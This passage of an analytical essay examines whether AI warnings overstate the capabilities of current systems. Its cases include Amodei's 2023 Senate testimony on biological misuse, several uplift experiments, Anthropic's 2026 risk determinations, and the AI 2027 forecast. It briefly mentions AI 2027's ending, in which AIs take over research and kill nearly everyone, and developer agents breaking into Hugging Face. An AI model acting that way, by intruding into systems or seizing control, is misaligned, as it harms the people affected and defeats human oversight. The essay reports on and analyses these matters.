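Critics also disagree about how the effect works. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AI companies attract venture capital with promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them. He bases this on AI leaders' statements, not on investors' decisions. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a manuscript highly critical of the warnings, argues instead that a financial bubble inflates the fear of superintelligence. They could both be partly right, but a correlation between warnings and investment would fit either account,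 and Swoboda's too.

Researchers might get better evidence by comparing how much money companies raised after prominent warnings and after new products. Even a clear effect would not show what investors had come to believe. If, as Belsunces Gonçalves says, investors are betting on the future, a warning could bring in billions without anyone overestimating the current model.

### How far a warner is responsible

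Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a mole could become cancerous within ten years. She knows from experience that many patients will think they already have cancer, and she can prevent most of the misunderstanding by saying that the mole is harmless now. If she leaves that out, she is partly responsible for the patient's fear, even though what she said was true. If she says it clearly and the patient still panics, we couldn't ask much more of her.

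The same considerations apply to people who warn about AI. They are more responsible for a misreading if it was easy to foresee and prevent, and also if they profit from it, so we should expect more care from a company than from a retired professor. American consumer law treats advertisements in roughly this way. The test is the overall impression an advertisement makes on a reasonable customer, and small print that contradicts the headline usually doesn't protect the advertiser.

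A disclaimer also has to reach the people who would otherwise be misled. OpenAI expressed its doubts about its GPT-2 decision in the post, but most people saw only a headline. The Center for AI Safety specified future systems in its 2023 press release, but not in the widely quoted 22-word statement. Adding the single word "future" would have put the qualification in the statement itself, and newspapers would have had to edit the quotation to remove it.

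Explaining why the warning comes now would often work better than a bare disclaimer. A listener who hears "I do not mean today's systems" still has to guess why the speaker is raising the issue now. If the speaker says that securing the grid takes ten years, the listener no longer needs to suppose that she has seen something frightening in the laboratory. She could also say what current systems fail at. "Our best agents still fail at most research tasks that take a person half a day" gives the public much more information than "today's systems are limited", and other people can check it.

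None of this helps people who think current systems are already powerful, because they can't truthfully say that their warnings are only about future systems. Amodei believes today's models are good enough to speed up AI research, so he would mislead people if he said he was talking only about the distant future. In 2014, Bostrom could truthfully say that his argument had nothing to do with the AI of the day. In the autumn of 2026, a developer whose agents had broken into Hugging Face could not credibly say the same.

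## Can later events show that a warning overstated what systems could do when it was made?

Whether a dangerous system appears by the date a warning gave does not show whether the warner judged the AI of the time correctly. Critics often conclude from a missed date that the warner overrated existing systems, and a warner whose prediction comes true claims to have been right all along. But a forecast date depends on estimates of how capable today's systems are, how fast they improve and whether their methods lead far enough, and a mistake about one of these can hide a mistake about another or look like one.

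Suppose a forecaster says that the best models can do tasks that take a person one hour, that this length doubles every six months, and that models will therefore do 16-hour tasks in two years. The table shows four ways she could be wrong.

| What was really true when she spoke | Task length after two years | What she got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models managed 15 minutes, doubling every 6 months | 4 hours | The level |
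| Models managed 1 hour, doubling every 12 months | 4 hours | The rate |
| Models managed 1 hour, doubling every 6 months, but the method hit a limit after a year | 4 hours | The path |
| Models managed 15 minutes, doubling every 4 months | 16 hours | The level and the rate, yet the forecast comes true |

Someone who sees only the result can't tell the first three rows apart. They would also judge her entirely correct in the last row, where she overrated the models by a factor of four.

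To find out whether a warning exaggerated what systems could do, we have to test the models that existed then. Researchers can sometimes do this years later, as METR did with GPT-2. But later testers may get more out of an old model than anyone could at the time, so tests from the period are better evidence of whether the warning was reasonable when it was made.

### What Amodei told the Senate in 2023

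Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 is a good case to check, because he described what models could do at the time, gave growth rates and named a date, and other people tested models from the same months. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) reports that Anthropic had spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether language models could help people misuse biology. Amodei said that some of the steps require specialised knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. His claim about current models was fairly modest. He said they could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", and called this "the first, nascent signs of risk".

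The growth rates he gave were for the inputs to AI systems. He said the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He said that multiplying the three gives a rough measure of a system's "power or intelligence". The product grows 5.7-fold a year at his lowest figures and 20-fold at his highest, which comes to between 32-fold over two years and 8,000-fold over three.

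He concluded that there was a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years, which could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. He called this a "straightforward extrapolation", but he gave no figure for how much more chip power would make unreliable answers reliable, so nobody can calculate a date from his growth rates. His forecast also assumes that larger models of the same kind would eventually supply the missing steps.

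He also attached a condition, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". A company can train a model to refuse dangerous questions and add filters that block dangerous answers without reducing the underlying model's knowledge. If companies do this and no attack follows, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. To test it, researchers need to know what the models can do with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of safeguards, and Anthropic was selling both by September 2026. Only the less restricted version would be a fair test of what he told the Senate.

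Amodei's warning lost some of its qualifications almost immediately. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, his spoken summary omits the condition about guardrails. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, had already said, "It's not even the future. It's here and now," though he mentioned the witnesses' two-year timeline in his next sentence. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) introduced Amodei as saying that AI "could help otherwise unskilled malevolent actors develop biological weapons", without giving a date in that sentence. The accompanying picture showed the ChatGPT logo. Readers could easily have taken this as a claim about ChatGPT, but a critic who holds Amodei to that claim would be criticising something he didn't say.

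### Were the models of 2023 as limited as he said?

Two experiments published in January 2024 used models from about the time of the hearing. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the research institute RAND by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), describes one of them. Teams of three played attackers in one of four invented scenarios. Four of the twelve main teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 to 9.

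The teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The experts found none of the plans detailed and accurate enough to carry out. Twelve teams is a small sample, and the reported figures imply a 95% range from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. But the internet-only teams averaged 3.5, so even a 0.8-point gain would leave the average plan in the scoring scale's "problematic" band. This is decent evidence against any claim made in 2023 that chatbots could already plan a large attack, but Amodei had claimed much less than that.

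One of RAND's findings does count somewhat against him. Mouton and colleagues found that the models' troubling answers mostly repeated information readily available online, whereas he had said that models could supply some information that wasn't. But one of their two models refused many detailed questions. Anthropic added its own biological safeguards after finding the risk, so its experts had presumably worked with a model that refused less often. Mouton and colleagues also stress that they did not measure how far the models were from being useful for such planning. A forecaster needs to know that distance, and a null result doesn't reveal it, because a model that is slightly too weak and one that is far too weak may both fail to improve a team's plan.

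The other experiment, reported in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, while the other half also had a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The version given to the biologists answered dangerous questions without refusing. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

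OpenAI judged that neither difference was statistically significant. It had corrected for testing many differences at once, which makes each one less likely to count as significant, and it acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. Critics mainly objected to this correction, according to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They had a point, because the correction guards against false alarms, but in a test meant to catch dangers, missing one is probably the worse mistake, as OpenAI acknowledges. Walsh also thinks both organisations overstated their conclusions, because they had tested planning and finding information but not whether anyone could make a weapon.

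On these results, "incompletely and unreliably" seems a fair description of the models of 2023. They may have helped trained biologists a little, but there is no sign that they could replace the expertise an attacker lacked. Still, Amodei's description was hard to contradict. "Some of these steps" could mean two or twenty, and outsiders couldn't check how many because Anthropic kept the details of its study private.

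### Two to three years later

The period he forecast ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the safeguards. Its policy required them for any model that it couldn't show to be far enough below the danger threshold, so the release doesn't show that his forecast came true early.

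Anthropic's fuller account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), adds that the company's previous model had not needed such measures and that it had prepared them in anticipation of later models. This preparation shows that Anthropic took its own forecast seriously. Like OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement about Astra, the account is better evidence of what the company didn't know than of what the model could do.

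Better evidence comes from an experiment that was under way when the first two years ended. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, so the trial came reasonably close to Amodei's condition.

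Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

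So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which means it doesn't show that AI made no difference. But the completion rate matters more for Amodei's forecast than the comparison does. Only 4 in 77 finished, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 13%, and far more should have if the models could fill in everything a novice was missing. The forecast had not come true for novices in a laboratory after two years.

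Amodei could reply that he was talking about missing knowledge, not manual skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that much of what they lacked was technique that a person has to learn by watching. But a warning about who could carry out an attack has to account for that kind of skill too.

The trial also showed that some people had overestimated what novices could do with the AI of the time. Hong and colleagues report that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The second figure is more than double the top of the range for the AI group, so the forecasters were clearly too optimistic about how many novices would finish. But they may not have been wrong about how much AI would help, because the predicted ratio between the groups, about 2.25,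 is still compatible with the results.

### What Anthropic says about its 2026 models

Evidence from the end of the forecast period comes mostly from Anthropic. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a safety report published with the model), Anthropic treated the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of "CB-2", which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who were already well resourced.

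CB-1 is close to what Amodei had forecast. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. If Mythos 5 had that ability, his forecast was roughly right and came true a month before its deadline.

A developer can treat a model as dangerous because it can't show that the model is safe, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July, and it did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gives "limited" help to people who otherwise lack the ability. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be much more informative than these labels, but nobody seems to have published such a trial.

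The outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1, released in September, probably fell short of CB-2, but they based this on evidence Anthropic had published rather than on tests of their own. They complained that Anthropic's judgment may have rested on fewer than ten human experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of these dangers, although it had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other risks.

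I would not assume that Anthropic exaggerates when it calls a model dangerous. Doing so may be good publicity, but it also commits the company to expensive safeguards that annoy paying customers. Still, outsiders have had the least chance to check the part of Amodei's forecast that looks most successful.

### Why novices and well-equipped teams get different answers

The trial results and Anthropic's judgment about well-resourced attackers can both be right, even apart from the newer models. Suppose success requires both the right knowledge and the practical skill to use it, and AI raises the chance of having the knowledge from 20% to 80%. A novice with a 5% chance of managing the practical work would go from a 1% chance of success to 4%, and a trained team with a 90% chance would go from 18% to 72%. AI quadruples the chance of success in both cases, but a trial with about 75 novices in each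 group would probably not detect the novices' gain, while the trained team's gain would alarm governments.

Trained people may also get better answers from the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and notice when a reply is wrong, whereas novices may not know what to ask next. The biologists in OpenAI's experiment gained more than the students, but they had the version that never refused. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much their training mattered.

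Amodei told the Senate that AI could widen the range of people capable of an attack. A model that mainly helps teams who already have a laboratory and trained staff makes existing threats worse but does much less to add new ones. The Mythos 5 system card's claim about well-resourced attackers therefore supports his forecast less than it first appears to, and the CB-1 label is more relevant.

He also forecast only a "substantial risk", so we would learn fairly little about his reasoning even if the dangerous ability clearly failed to appear. Suppose we thought the real chance in 2023 was equally likely to have been 30% or 5%. If the ability then failed to appear, our confidence in the 30% figure should fall from 50% to about 42%. Whatever we decide about the forecast, the evidence for or against his description of the 2023 models still comes from experiments with those models.

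### How AI 2027 described the agents of 2025

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, they then kill nearly everyone. A reader who knew only that ending might expect the scenario to begin by overstating what AI could do in 2025.

AI 2027 titles its entry for mid-2025 "Stumbling Agents". In it, AI assistants can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they are unreliable in practice and few people use them. The entry makes a stronger claim about specialised coding agents, which it describes as beginning to transform programming and sometimes saving hours or even days. A METR experiment from the first half of 2025 gives some reason for caution about that claim. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer on jobs in their own projects when they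 could use AI tools. Agents can sometimes save a day and still waste time on average, but most readers of the scenario would have expected a gain.

Strictly speaking, these were forecasts, since mid-2025 was still a few months away, but at that range they were nearly level claims.

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Their predictions had started from published benchmark scores, so the shortfall looks mainly like an error about the rate of progress. The percentages are rough because the authors were grading their own work and had to choose how to combine very different measures. But they had published enough numbers for someone else to redo the grading, which Amodei had not done in 2023.

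The scenario has AI systems outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75% it would take 31 months, until November 2027. These estimates are crude because they stretch the timeline evenly, while the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had already moved his median estimate to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

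If 2027 ends without such a system, critics will have good grounds for saying that *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. Some will surely also say that it was hype about the chatbots of 2025, but they will have a much weaker case, because its description of the agents was unflattering and, apart from the remarks about coding, about right.

### When the date arrives

Amodei's Senate warning would mean something different if he repeated it today. The table compares what some typical wordings meant in July 2023 with what they would mean at the end of 2026.

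| Wording | Said in July 2023 | Said at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "In two to three years, AI may be able to do X" | A forecast for mid-2025 to mid-2026 | A new forecast, for the end of 2028 to the end of 2029 |
| "By mid-2026, AI will be able to do X" | A forecast three years ahead | A claim that some existing system can do X |
| "Today's systems show the first signs of X" | A level claim about models like GPT-4 | A level claim about far stronger models, which needs new evidence |
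| "AI could one day do X" | A forecast with no date | The same |

Someone who keeps warning that a danger is "two to three years" away never has to face a missed date, because each new warning pushes the date back. But she should explain why it moved. If she said in 2023 that the danger was three years away and says the same in 2026, then the 2023 models were weaker than she thought, progress has been slower than she expected, or the task has turned out to be harder. She can correct any of these and keep the forecast, but until she says which one she got wrong, nobody can tell how much to trust the new date.

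Someone who repeats a forecast with a fixed date makes a stronger claim about current systems each year. If time horizons double every seven months, for example, the forecast that AI will do month-long tasks by 2033 is on schedule only if the best model has a horizon of about four seconds in 2023, 26 minutes in 2028 and 15.5 hours in 2031. The defence "I was never talking about today's models" therefore gets weaker each year and no longer holds in 2033.

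Anthropic has gone from forecasting a substantial risk to saying that its existing models pose one. In 2023 its chief executive forecast such a risk in two to three years. In 2026, explaining the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the biological and cybersecurity abilities of its Mythos-class models "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". Anyone who doubts the 2026 claim can ask to test the model with its filters off.
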